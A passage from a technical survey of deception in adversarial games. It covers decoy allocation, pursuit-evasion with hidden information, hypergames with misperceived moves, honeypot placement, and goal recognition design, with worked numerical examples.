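The greedy argument would also fail if the defender could affect the attacker's journey. In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026), the defender raises the cost of roads instead of assigning resources to goals, so its choices can change where the attacker goes next. In an example where only the attacker has a secret and the priors are again 0.6 and 0.4, both types of attacker randomise, each sometimes following the other's best path until the two paths separate. In the resource game's equilibrium, by contrast, an attacker bound for the less likely goal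 always takes the same path.

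## Games in which both sides influence the evidence

In the two-goal path game, only the attacker produces evidence. But in many conflicts the observer's actions affect what it sees, and sometimes both sides have information to hide. The equilibrium approach extends to these cases, but the calculations either grow quickly or need stronger simplifying assumptions.

### A defender that strengthens decoys

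In the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game of Pan and colleagues, the defender is the deceiver and the attacker is the observer. The defender knows which of several candidate assets is real, and the attacker must infer which. The real asset is drawn at random from a prior that both sides know. At each step, the attacker moves along an edge of a graph and the defender simultaneously assigns that step's resources to one asset. The defender tries to maximize the resources at the real asset, and the attacker tries to minimize them. The game ends when the attacker reaches any asset, even a decoy, or when time runs out.

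The attacker's evidence is the record of where the defender allocated resources. The attacker's own moves give it no direct evidence about the real asset, but they can affect what it sees next, because the defender may allocate resources differently depending on the position those moves create. An attacker that delays sees more allocations, but it also gives the defender more time to strengthen the real asset.

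Pan and colleagues work through an example on a 4-by-4 grid with two assets and a time limit of ten steps. The prior is 0.2 for asset 0 and 0.8 for asset 1. The defender gains 1 for each step's resources it puts at the real asset, and loses 25 if the attacker gets there. In equilibrium, it randomises its first allocation:

| Real asset | Prior | Probability of strengthening asset 0 first | Prior × probability |
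|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.128 |

If the attacker sees the first resources go to asset 0, its belief that asset 0 is real rises from 0.2 to 0.142/(0.142 + 0.128), or about 0.53. On one of the routes the attacker may then take, the defender keeps strengthening asset 0 whichever asset is real. These later allocations carry no information, so the attacker's beliefs stay at 0.53 and 0.47 until it reaches a cell where it must turn towards one asset or the other. The table gives the defender's payoffs from that cell onward.

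| Attacker turns towards | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real | Average under the attacker's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 0 | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
| Asset 1 | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The two averages are equal, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either move. A defender of asset 1 wants the attacker to choose asset 0, but it can't imitate a defender of asset 0 too often. If it strengthened asset 0 first with probability 0.3 instead of 0.16, the attacker's belief in asset 0 would be only about 0.37, and the attacker would turn towards asset 1.

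A defender of asset 0 puts its first resources on the decoy, asset 1, 29% of the time. An attacker that sees this allocation becomes about 92% sure that asset 1 is real, and so has good reason to go there instead of to asset 0.

The defender's average payoff in equilibrium is −16.68. If the attacker knew the real asset, it would take the shortest path there while the defender put everything on that asset, and the average would be 0.2 × (−19) + 0.8 × (−21) = −20.6. Hiding the asset therefore gains the defender 3.92, or 19% of the full-information loss. This percentage depends on the example's penalty of 25, so it is a poor guide to how much deception would gain in other games.

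Pan and colleagues also tested what happens when one side abandons its equilibrium strategy. Against the equilibrium attacker, a defender that always strengthens the real asset still averages −16.68, and one that always strengthens the decoy averages −16.88, so deception seems to make almost no difference until the attacker adapts. An attacker that knew the defender always strengthened the real asset could identify that asset from the first allocation, which would lower the defender's average to −20.6.

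Similarly, the attacker loses nothing against the equilibrium defender by always taking the shortest path to asset 1. But a defender that knew the attacker would do this could put everything on the real asset and raise its average to −16.

### Turning the game into two linear programs

The defender's early allocations affect the attacker's beliefs, which affect the payoff from later allocations. Written out directly, the defender's problem multiplies unknown probabilities from different steps by one another, which makes it hard to solve. Pan and colleagues remove these products by changing the variables. Their unknowns are the joint probabilities of a real asset, a history of play and the next allocation. The figures 0.142 and 0.128 are two of them. Each later one follows from the one before:

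new joint probability = previous joint probability × chance that the attacker's move leads to its new position × probability of the new allocation

The program treats the left-hand side as a single unknown, so no products remain. For each real asset, the joint probabilities of all the allocations that could follow a history must add up to the joint probability of reaching that history. A second set of constraints gives each history a guaranteed payoff, which cannot exceed what the defender would get after any move the attacker might make there. The program maximises the guaranteed payoff at the start of the game. Dividing each joint probability by the total for its asset and history then recovers the defender's strategy, as in 0.142/0.2 = 0.71.

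The attacker's strategy comes from the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Its unknowns describe the attacker's moves after each history. These moves don't depend on which asset is real, because the attacker doesn't know. The dual minimises the defender's payoff, averaged over the prior. Both programs have the same optimal value, and together their solutions form a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The method doesn't need to adjust strategies and beliefs repeatedly to make them consistent.

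The drawback is that the programs can be very large, because they need separate variables for every history. On a grid where moves always succeed, the attacker has up to four moves and the defender has two allocations, so each history can continue in up to eight ways. Ten steps could produce 8^10 histories, or about a billion, and with two assets each history adds five variables to the defender's program. The edges of the grid and games that end early reduce the number of histories, but it still grows exponentially with the time limit. With a fixed time limit, it grows only polynomially with the number of positions, moves and assets.

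The two-goal path game avoids this growth because its defender needs to remember only the attacker's closest distance to one goal. The linear programs are more general, since they allow moves with uncertain results and any number of assets, but they are practical only for short games.

### Deception as a means to an end

Pan and colleagues call deception purposeful when the deceiver uses it only to improve its own result. They contrast this with "deception for the sake of deception", in which a planner maximises a separate measure of how badly it misleads the observer.

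*Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023) takes the second approach. The evader knows more than the pursuer and maximises both a deception payoff and its original payoff, the time until capture. If the original payoff has no weight, the evader aims only to deceive.

In *Deception in Differential Games*, Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024) side with Pan and colleagues in treating deception as a tool for improving the outcome of the game. Rostobaya and colleagues also judge deception in the Eater and Mover game by its effect on the outcome. This view is partly true by definition, because a player that deceives in equilibrium cannot gain by stopping. The informative results are about when deception helps and which kind of deception helps.

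### A chase in which both sides have secrets

*Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) simulates a chase between two drones. The evader has 40 steps to reach one of two harbours, and only it knows which. The pursuer tries to be close to the evader at the end. Only the pursuer knows whether its own manoeuvrability is high or low, which determines how far it moves for a given effort.

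Each drone sees the other's position and compares every movement with what each possible type would have done, allowing for random disturbances. This lets the pursuer recover from a badly mistaken initial belief. For example, if it starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the true harbour, and the movements it sees are 100 times as likely from an evader bound there as from one bound for the other harbour, the odds become 100 to 9, a probability of about 0.92.

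In a full perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each drone would have to anticipate how its future moves would change both sides' beliefs. This is hard to compute, so Huang and Zhu use a simpler equilibrium. Each drone plans its remaining steps as if beliefs would never change again, makes one move, updates its beliefs and plans again. They also assume linear motion and quadratic costs, so they can calculate each move from a formula.

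The simplification removes an important motive for deception, because a drone that expects beliefs to stay fixed sees no benefit in making a misleading move. The simulated evader is ambiguous instead because, until the last step, its cost function penalises distance from both harbours about equally. Huang and Zhu call its deception rational because it pursues its deceptive aims at the lowest cost, but they assume the aims themselves. Their model therefore can't show that ambiguity would arise from the evader's interest in reaching its harbour.

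Updating its beliefs helped the pursuer by making false intelligence about the harbour have far less effect on the final distance between the drones. If the pursuer's initial probability for the true harbour was above about 0.65, updating lowered both drones' costs, which is possible because the game isn't zero-sum.

Huang and Zhu also tried two simpler pursuers against an evader that ignored them. One copied the evader's path a step behind, and the other stayed still until it was confident which harbour was the target. Both finished close to the evader but at a much higher cost, and the waiting pursuer's cost rose exponentially with the delay. A pursuer that cannot learn the target quickly does better to act on its current belief than to wait.

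The pursuer can also deceive the evader about its own manoeuvrability before the chase. In the simulations, a pursuer with low manoeuvrability benefited from posing as one with high manoeuvrability, because it identified the harbour sooner and its beliefs fluctuated less. Posing as less manoeuvrable did not help a pursuer with high manoeuvrability. Huang and Zhu conclude that answering deception with deception does not always work.

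The disguise also helps only if the evader cares how close the pursuer gets. An evader that doesn't care will follow the same route whatever it believes about the pursuer. These results come from one simulated scenario, so they show that counter-deception can fail but don't establish a general rule about when it works.

### Attackers that hide their speed

In a differential game, players control continuous motion. In pursuit games of this kind, moving at top speed is almost always best when every player knows everything relevant. Shishika and colleagues ask whether an attacker could gain by moving more slowly to hide what it can do.

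In their game, a turret at the centre of a circle turns at a limited speed and captures an attacker by pointing at it. Two attackers approach from outside and try to reach the circle. Either both are fast or both are slow, and the turret doesn't know which. From some starting positions, the number of attackers that get through depends on which way the turret turns first:

| Turret's first turn | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
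|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 0 | 2 |
| Anticlockwise | 1 | 1 |

In the table, the turret commits to a direction at the start. The turret would do better to wait for evidence, since it would recognise fast attackers as soon as either one exceeded the slow speed. But fast attackers can stay at the slow speed and follow the same course as slow ones, so their movements reveal nothing. Shishika and colleagues call this an information-limiting strategy.

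As the attackers approach, the turret has a shrinking range of directions from which it could still achieve the best result against either speed. If that range disappears before the turret can capture anyone, it has to guess their speed. Fast attackers can speed up once the turret has guessed wrong, so the evidence arrives too late to be useful.

The attackers risk nothing by doing this. Otherwise, slow attackers in these positions could not be sure of getting anyone through, and fast attackers could be sure of getting only one through. In either case, a wrong guess by the turret can let one more through.

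The turret can sometimes avoid the dilemma. There may be a range of directions from which it could capture either attacker even if both were fast. If the turret reaches this range before it closes, it can pursue both attackers in the order that works against slow ones and still be sure of capturing one if they are fast. The attackers then gain nothing by hiding their speed. Shishika and colleagues prove that if the turret faces conflicting directions and cannot reach this range in time, the attackers can force it to guess. Their map of starting positions shows that such situations are not rare.

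They don't specify how to make the guess, because the right choice depends on the application. Suppose a turret must commit to a direction at the start and assigns probability p to the attackers being fast. Turning clockwise lets through 2p attackers on average and turning anticlockwise lets through one, so clockwise is better if p is below one half. Minimizing the worst-case loss instead means turning anticlockwise, which lets one attacker through even when both are slow and turning clockwise would have stopped them.

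### An observer that plans for the worst case

The Eater in Rostobaya and colleagues' game also has no prior, and it needs a rule for ambiguous steps, which change the Mover's distance to both goals equally. After each ambiguous step, it adds the bananas it has already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance to that goal. The total is the most it could eat at that goal if the Mover went straight there. The Eater then eats from the goal with the lower total, or half a banana from each if the totals are equal. After any other step, it eats from the goal that the Mover approached.

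Rostobaya and colleagues prove that exaggeration cannot benefit the Mover against this rule. A step towards the decoy draws the Eater there and can save the Mover up to one banana at the real goal during later ambiguous steps. But the Mover must also take an extra step back towards the real goal, and the Eater eats one banana there during that step, so the Mover breaks even at best.

On the street grid, with B as the real goal, the rule gives these results:

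| Mover's route | Bananas eaten at B |
|---|---|
| Five blocks north, then five east | 7.5 |
| Two west, five north, then seven east | 8.5 |
| Five east, then five north | 10 |

The second route is the 14-step walk that leads a cost-based recogniser to assign nearly all the probability to the wrong goal. In this game, the Mover loses one more banana on it than on the direct, ambiguous route. The third route is as short as the first, but its early steps east reveal the goal. Those steps also leave B with the lower total, so the Eater keeps eating there while the Mover walks north. The Eater would also have eaten ten bananas if it had known the goal from the start, so this Mover gains nothing by keeping its goal secret.

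In Rostobaya and colleagues' example, the Mover loses four bananas if it makes the ambiguous moves first, five if it heads openly for the goal first, and six if it exaggerates. Ambiguity therefore still works against a cautious observer, even though exaggeration does not.

The Eater's caution can also reduce the number of bananas it gets. From one starting position, the cautious Eater gets six bananas if the second goal is real and three if the first is. An Eater that always splits its banana evenly after ambiguous moves would get seven if the second goal is real, but only 1.5 if the first is.

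## Hypergames, in which players misperceive the game

In the games of the last three sections, the observer lacks some information but knows what kind of information it lacks. It knows all the deceiver's possible types and the rules of the game, and usually shares a prior with the deceiver. Real deception often works on people who don't know they lack information. If it has never occurred to a guard that an intruder might climb the wall, the guard in effect gives climbing a probability of zero. When the intruder appears on top of the wall, the guard can't use Bayes' rule to form a new belief, just as the defender couldn't after an unexpected move in the two-goal path game.

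In a hypergame, each player chooses sensibly given its own view of the game, but that view may be wrong. A player can be wrong about the other players' preferences, their options, or even who the players are. An opponent who sees the game correctly but chooses badly is a different case. Peter Bennett coined the term in 1977 and developed the idea as a model of conflict in *Hypergames* (1980). According to *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), Bennett objected to Bayesian games because real players don't use probabilities to work out what their opponents want.

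Kulkarni and Fu (2021) argue in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* that hypergames are usually easier to solve than Bayesian games. Solving a Bayesian game means finding best responses for every belief a player might reach, whereas a hypergame usually requires solving only a few ordinary games, one for each view of the game.

### Levels of awareness

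A hypergame's level describes how much the players know about each other's views of the game. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, credit the standard scheme to Wang and colleagues. At level 0, everyone sees the same game. At level 1, the players see different games and nobody realises it. At level 2, at least one player knows that the views differ. At level 3, at least one player knows that another player knows the views differ.

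*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a player who has never heard of Scissors. Paper looks like the obvious choice to that player, since it beats Rock and ties with itself. The table shows how a round would go at each level, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Level | What the players know | Play | Player 1's average payoff |
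|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both know all three moves | Both choose at random with equal odds | 0 |
| 1 | Player 2 doesn't know about Scissors, and player 1 doesn't realise this | Player 1 chooses at random, player 2 plays Paper | 0 |
| 2 | Player 1 knows that player 2 doesn't know about Scissors | Player 1 plays Scissors, player 2 plays Paper | 1 |
| 3 | Player 2 has found out about Scissors, and knows that player 1 is unaware of this | Player 1 plays Scissors, player 2 plays Rock | −1 |

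Player 2's mistake doesn't hurt player 2 on average until player 1 knows about it. Most hypergame models of deception are therefore at level 2, where the deceiver knows what its unsuspecting opponent gets wrong.

Bennett used the term "strategic surprise" for an outcome that a player had not known was possible. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare the missing Scissors to a hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940, when German forces attacked through the Ardennes, a route the French command had largely discounted.

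### A move the observer thinks impossible

The observer also learns from being surprised. After losing to Scissors once, player 2 knows that Scissors exists. Kulkarni and Fu study deceivers who have to plan for this learning, in games where the two sides take turns moving around a graph. The deceiver tries to reach a goal and the observer tries to prevent it. The observer knows where the goal is but doesn't know everything the deceiver can do.

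Their main example has four positions, or states. The game starts at s2, and the deceiver's goal is s0.

| State | Who moves | Available moves |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | Nobody | The deceiver has won |
| s1 | Deceiver | a1 leads to s0, a2 does not |
| s2 | Observer | b1 leads to s1, b2 leads to s3 |
| s3 | Deceiver | a1 and a2 both lead back to s2 |

An observer that knows about a1 will always choose b2. The game then goes back and forth between s2 and s3 forever, and the deceiver never wins.

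Now suppose the observer thinks the deceiver can only use a2. In the game the observer perceives, s0 can't be reached, so b1 and b2 look equally safe. The deceiver's best plan is to wait, using a2, the move the observer already knows about, to return to s2 each time the game reaches s3. If the observer ever chooses b1, the game moves to s1, where the deceiver uses a1 for the first time and wins.

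The deceiver could also use a1 at s3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because a2 leads to s2 as well. The observer would see the move, add a1 to its list of the deceiver's possible actions, realise that b1 is dangerous, and choose b2 from then on.

Kulkarni and Fu describe the observer's learning with a rule they call an inference mechanism. It takes the moves the observer already knows about and the move it has just seen, and returns a new list of moves that must include the one just seen and can include others. For example, someone who believes that a person can climb one or two stairs at a time, and then sees that person jump five, can infer that three and four are possible too. The rule determines what the observer believes after an event it had considered impossible, a case that Bayes' rule does not cover.

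Whether the deceiver wins from s2 depends on what counts as winning. A player wins surely if it is guaranteed to reach its goal in a finite number of steps, whatever the opponent does. It wins almost surely if it reaches the goal with probability one, with no limit on how long this takes. The deceiver cannot win surely from s2, because the observer might choose b2 every time. But if the observer has a 50% chance of choosing b1 on each turn, the chance that it avoids b1 for ten turns is 1 in 1,024. If it has a 10% chance of choosing b1 on each turn, the chance that it avoids b1 is about 35% after ten turns and 0.5% after fifty. In both cases the chance of avoiding b1 shrinks towards zero, so the deceiver wins almost surely.

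Kulkarni and Fu prove that hiding moves never helps a deceiver that needs to win surely. An observer who underestimates the deceiver mistakes some dangerous moves for safe ones, but still recognizes every safe move as safe. So wherever an informed observer could keep the deceiver from winning, a misinformed one could also do so by luck.

The almost-sure result depends on the strong assumption that the observer assigns positive probability to every move that looks safe. An observer that always chose b2 would never lose, even though it knew no more than one that chose at random.

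To measure the benefit on a larger problem, Kulkarni and Fu used a capture-the-flag game on a 5-by-5 grid. The deceiver had to take two flags from the observer's territory, and the observer didn't know at first that the deceiver could jump over walls and cut fences. Kulkarni and Fu defined the value of deception as the share of the states from which the deceiver would lose to an informed observer, but wins with probability 1 against a misinformed observer.

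| Deceiver's task | States in the game | Wins against an informed observer | Extra wins through deception | Value of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both flags in any order | 6,388 | 6,133 | 237 | 0.93 |
| Take them in a fixed order without colliding with the observer | 4,880 | 4,724 | 144 | 0.92 |

The high values result partly from the definition. In both games the deceiver could win from at least 96% of states without hiding anything, and deception let it win from most of the rest.

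### False labels and believable behaviour

An observer can also know every possible move but be wrong about what each state represents. Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Labeling*, call this a misperception of labels. In their example, an agent wants to reach state 5, but the observer thinks it wants to reach state 2. At state 4 it is the observer's turn, and it could keep the agent from state 5 by moving to state 3. But the observer believes the agent could force its way from state 3 to state 2, so it moves to state 5, the agent's real goal.

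In this example the observer is certain of the wrong goal and plays well against it, rather than choosing between candidate goals. A recogniser whose list of candidates leaves out the real goal would be in much the same position.

Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues use subjective rationalisability to predict what a mistaken player will do. A strategy is subjectively rationalisable for a player if, in that player's view of the game, it is a best response to a strategy that would also make sense for the opponent. The observer's move to state 5 is a blunder in the real game, but it is subjectively rationalisable because it makes sense in the game the observer thinks it is playing.

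The test also applies to the deceiver's moves, because the observer expects the deceiver to act rationally too. If the deceiver makes a move that would be irrational in the observer's version of the game, the observer can conclude that its version is wrong. A person who watches the convoy reach a decoy and drive on can draw the same conclusion. A stealthy deceiver therefore makes only moves that look rational in the observer's version, until it reaches a state from which it can win whatever the observer knows.

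In these games, a move looks rational under either of two conditions:

- The observer thinks the player making the move can win from the current state, and the move keeps that player in a winning position.
- The observer thinks that player has already lost, in which case any move is as good as another.

The second condition gives the deceiver a lot of freedom. While the observer believes it is safe, no action by the deceiver can look like a mistake to it. The condition restricts the deceiver only where the observer thinks the deceiver is winning, because turning down an apparent victory would reveal that the deceiver has another goal.

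The defender can also be the party with the secret. In *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2020), a network defender sets up a honeypot, a decoy machine that an intruder mistakes for a real one. In the case study, the attacker has to break into two of six machines without touching the decoy, but doesn't know which machine is the decoy. The defender can respond by suspending services that aren't critical. If the attacker knew about the decoy, the defender could protect the network when play starts from any of 131 states. When the attacker is misinformed, that number rises to 193. The game's actual starting state is among the 193, although the attacker believes it can win from there.

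### Traps and fake targets

A defender with a limited number of decoys has to decide what kind to use. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds, both of which stop any attacker who enters them. A trap looks like an ordinary place, while a fake target looks like something worth attacking. On a computer network, a trap could be a security hole that the defender has secretly repaired but left looking open, and a fake target could be a decoy data server. In the terms of deceptive path planning, traps correspond to dissimulation (hiding something real) and fake targets to simulation (showing something false).

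The attacker in this study doesn't know that decoys exist. The defender knows where they are and tries to lead the attacker into one without doing anything the attacker would consider irrational.

Kulkarni and colleagues find that the better choice depends on how the attacker moves. A greedy attacker always makes a move that reduces the number of steps it needs to be sure of reaching a target. A randomising attacker might make any move after which it can still be sure of reaching one. In one of their examples, an attacker at state s5 is two moves from a real target, but it could also go to s7, which is further from any real target. The table shows what happens if the defender puts a decoy at s7.

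| Attacker | Trap at s7 | Fake target at s7 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Ignores s7 and heads for the real target | Goes to s7, now the nearest apparent target, and is stopped |
| Randomising | May go either way | May go either way |

A trap catches only attackers who were going to pass through it anyway, while a fake target also attracts greedy attackers who would have gone elsewhere. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that against greedy attackers, a set of fake targets protects at least as many states as traps in the same places. Against randomising attackers, the two protect the same states, because a fake target doesn't change which moves those attackers consider acceptable. They also prove that decoys certain to work against a randomising attacker also work against a greedy one. An attacker can therefore make deception less effective by being less predictable, without knowing anything about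 the decoys.

They illustrated these results with a cat protecting two pieces of cheese from a mouse on a 7-by-7 grid. The cat could place two traps, two fake cheeses, or one of each. They measured the value of deception as the share of the mouse's winning states from which the cat could lead it into a decoy. The best place for a first trap was right next to a real cheese, where it cut off the final approach. This gave a value of 0.28, and a second trap raised it to 0.50. When the cat had one decoy of each kind, the best place for the fake cheese was the centre of the grid, where it could draw in a mouse from the far corner before the mouse got near the real cheeses.

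They also placed five decoys on random graphs with 150 states and examined four of these graphs in detail. In one, traps seemed to be worth more than fake targets, which the theorem rules out for decoys in the same places. This happened because the placement method picks the best single location, keeps it, and then looks for the next. The best location for one fake target had a value of 0.75, and adding the best second location raised the value to only 0.792. A different pair, starting from a location worth 0.68, would have reached 0.806. The method examines far fewer arrangements than a full search, but a defender who uses it cannot assume that fake targets will always be worth more than traps.

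The more serious limitation is that real attackers often know that honeypots exist, even if they don't know where. Kovach and colleagues describe a Bayesian model by Carroll and Grosu in which the attacker knows that any machine might be a honeypot and can test it before attacking. In equilibrium, the defender could disguise every honeypot as a normal computer, or every normal computer as a honeypot, and either was better for the defender than being truthful. Decoys can be useful against a suspicious attacker, but the theorems about traps and fake targets don't show how much protection decoys would give against one.

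### When the deceiver misjudges the observer

The main objection to all of these results is that the deceiver has to know exactly what its opponent gets wrong. In the capture-the-flag game, it must also know how the observer learns. Kulkarni and Fu assume that an observer who sees the deceiver jump in one direction will realise that it can jump in every direction, but an observer who sees it cut a fence will learn only about cutting. A more imaginative observer might respond to the cut fence by watching the walls too, which could ruin a plan that depended on jumping later.

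How much a wrong assumption harms a player depends on the game. In the four-state example it does no harm, because a deceiver whose secret is already known would have lost anyway. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays Scissors loses every round to an opponent who has secretly learned this, whereas a player who chose at random would, on average, win as many rounds as they lost.

Hypergame theorists can reply that a deceiver who is unsure of its opponent's awareness should use a higher level. The general definition in Kulkarni and Fu's 2020 chapter allows any number of levels, so a model can include an observer who knows about the deception and pretends not to. But each higher level assumes the deceiver knows something that is usually harder to find out, such as what the observer believes about the deceiver's beliefs rather than just what the observer believes. Trencsenyi and colleagues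 stop at level 3, partly because people rarely reason further and partly to keep the calculations manageable.

A more useful reply comes from Russell Vane, whose version of hypergames Kovach and colleagues describe in detail. The player lists several views its opponent might hold and gives each a probability. It then adjusts the expected payoff of each strategy for what Vane calls the fear of being outguessed:

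adjusted payoff = expected payoff − g × (expected payoff − worst-case payoff)

Here g is the player's estimate of the chance that the opponent will find the right counter-move. A player who always plays Scissors against an opponent expected to play Paper has an expected payoff of 1 and a worst case of −1, so the adjusted payoff is 1 − 2g. Choosing at random with equal odds gives an adjusted payoff of 0 whatever g is, so exploiting the opponent's ignorance is better only if g is below one half.

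This makes the risk explicit, but it also brings back the subjective probabilities that Bennett wanted to avoid. A deceiver who underestimates g will still be vulnerable to a counter-move. The remaining difference from a Bayesian game is that the opponent doesn't have to share these probabilities or even know that the deceiver is using them.

### How an observer might discover its mistake

Most of the work on graphs studies the deceiver's side, but some earlier research on repeated hypergames examines how a misinformed player could correct its view. Kovach and colleagues summarise several results by Gharesifard and Cortés, including one on situations in which neither player moves, although at least one expects the other to. If an opponent keeps passing up what looks like a better option, the observer has probably misunderstood what the opponent wants. A player can also try exploratory actions,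 which break the deadlock and reduce its misperception. If only one player explores, the game settles on an outcome that is rational for that player, but if both do, they may cycle without settling.

Gharesifard and Cortés also propose swap learning, a way to learn from an opponent's choices. When the opponent makes a move that doesn't fit the observer's model, the observer revises its belief about how the opponent ranks the outcomes. This reduces the misperception but can leave the observer with contradictory beliefs. A modified version keeps the beliefs consistent by assuming that the opponent has perfect information and always plays its best strategy. A deceiver who knew about that assumption could exploit it by making misleading moves, which the observer would take as sincere signs of the deceiver's preferences.

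Researchers first used hypergame theory to analyse past conflicts and have only partly adapted it to live ones. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that could apply to artificial agents and found that practical systems often use simplified versions of the theory. Trencsenyi (2025) continues to argue for models in which each player interprets the interaction in its own way, because standard game theory leaves out differences between players.

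Learning from unexpected moves works poorly against a stealthy deceiver, who makes none until it can already win. The observer can do better by being careful about choices that seem not to matter. In the four-state example, b1 and b2 look equally safe, but only b1 becomes dangerous if the deceiver has an extra move at s1. An observer that allowed for moves its opponent hadn't shown would choose b2 every time. It would need some idea of what those moves might be, but wouldn't need to know whether the deceiver has them.

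## Redesigning the environment so that goals show earlier

Like the defender who blocks edges before a security game begins, an observer can change the environment in advance. An airport, for example, could move its barriers so that passengers' routes show sooner where they are heading. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) turned this idea into a general method. It measures how long an agent could keep its goal hidden in a given setting, then looks for small changes that would shorten that time. This is done before any agent arrives, so the calculations don't have to be fast.

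### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren and colleagues first assume that agents always take a shortest path, that their moves always succeed, and that the observer sees them at every step. They call the beginning of a path non-distinctive if shortest paths to at least two candidate goals can begin that way. The worst-case distinctiveness of a setting is the number of steps in the longest non-distinctive beginning.

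Their example is a room five squares wide and five deep, a smaller version of the street grid. Passengers enter at the middle of the bottom row, six steps from a gate in each top corner. A passenger can walk four steps straight up the middle before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier directly in front of the entrance lowers it to 0, because the first step must now be left or right. Both gates are still six steps away.

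In larger settings there are too many shortest paths to list, so Keren and colleagues use a planner to find the longest beginning that shortest paths to two goals can share. They imagine two agents who start together, one bound for each goal. A step taken together counts as slightly less than two separate steps, and the agents cannot rejoin once they split up, so the joint plan with the lowest total keeps them together as long as possible. The reduction must be small enough that taking a longer path never lowers the total.

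*Goal Recognition Design*, a tutorial by Keren and Yeoh (2019), assigns a cost of 10,000 to a separate step and 19,980 to a joint one. In the airport example, splitting up immediately costs 120,000 in total, and sharing the four steps up the middle lowers this to 119,920. Sharing more steps would lower the total by 20 per step but add at least one detour costing thousands. With more than two goals, the method repeats the calculation for every pair and takes the highest value.

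Keren and colleagues improve the setting by removing actions, provided that no candidate goal becomes more costly to reach. They choose the smallest set of removals that lowers the measure as far as possible. Their search tries removing only actions on the two paths that share the longest beginning, since any other removal would leave those paths in place.

### An allowance for detours

A deceiver doesn't have to take a shortest path. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, give each agent a budget of extra steps. The budget covers both people who don't know the building well and deceivers with time to spare. They prove that a larger budget never lowers the worst-case distinctiveness, and note that the barrier in front of the entrance helps only if the budget is below two steps.

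With two spare steps, a passenger can go left, up, and right into the middle column, then walk three steps up. After six steps both gates are two steps away, so the passenger can still reach either gate in eight steps. The table compares this barrier with two longer ones. One blocks the way up from the middle three squares of the bottom row. The other keeps the barrier at the entrance and adds a wall between the two left-hand columns and the rest of the room, open only in the bottom row. Every design leaves both gates six steps from the entrance.

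| Spare steps | Open room | One move blocked | Three moves blocked | Five moves blocked (full wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

If agents have two spare steps, the single barrier has no effect. Even with the full wall, an agent can still conceal its goal to some extent by stepping to one side and coming back.

However, the barrier makes the ambiguous route less efficient. In the open room, walking up the middle wastes no steps. With the barrier in place, reaching the top of the middle column takes two extra steps, which lowers the rationality measure from 1 to 6/8 = 0.75. A deceiver in a hurry may not have time for them, and an observer that watches for wasted steps can now notice them.

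In the two-goal path game, an attacker bound for the less likely gate would find an average of 2 units of resources there in the open room, 3 with one move blocked, 4 with three blocked and 6 with the full wall. It would also find 6 if the defender knew its goal from the start. Blocking one move therefore removes only a quarter of the attacker's advantage, although it lowers the worst-case distinctiveness for efficient agents to zero. Attackers bound for the left-hand gate sometimes step right first, so a first step to the right does not prove a right-hand goal.

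Keren and colleagues also study a narrower case called bounded deception. Only agents heading for one particular goal have a budget, and they use it to follow a shortest path to a different goal. In the airport, two spare steps let such an agent walk five steps towards the wrong gate. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2020) point out in their survey *Goal Recognition Design* that with four spare steps the agent can go all the way to the wrong gate before revealing itself, and the observer needs a longer barrier. The 14-step walk on the street grid is a deception of this kind. It begins by going west, so closing the first block to the north would not affect it.

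Both early papers tested their methods on four planning domains. In the second, each agent could take up to four extra steps, or up to two in the logistics domain.

| Domain | Problems improved, efficient agents | Average reduction | Problems improved, agents with a budget | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 21% | 3.45 | 42% | 1.67 |
| IPC-Grid+ | 47% | 3.36 | 61% | 2.78 |
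| Logistics | 14% | 3.46 | 87% | 4.51 |
| Block words | 9% | 1.00 | 35% | 1.30 |

The second test used different problems, including much smaller ones in logistics, and agents with a budget start with more ambiguity to remove, so the higher success rates on the right don't show that detours make redesign easier. A design can also lower the measure by several steps and still leave a deceiver plenty of opportunity to hide its goal.

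The designer sets the budget by guessing how far the opponent will stray from the best plan. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, express the budget as a ratio, so a budget of 1.5 admits every loop-free plan costing up to 1.5 times as much as the best one. They suggest raising the budget to guard against deception, but a deceiver willing to exceed it will still get past the design.

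### Gaps in what the observer sees

An observer with few sensors may also miss the step that reveals an agent's goal. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* (2016) therefore counts the steps an agent can take before the visible part of its path reveals that goal, and includes adding a sensor among the possible changes to the environment.

In the survey's version of the airport, the squares on either side of the entrance have no sensors. With the barrier in place, a passenger's first step is invisible, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 1 instead of 0. One sensor to the right of the entrance brings it back to 0, because a passenger who sets off without being detected must have gone left. A sensor is also easier to justify than a wall because it doesn't lengthen anyone's route.

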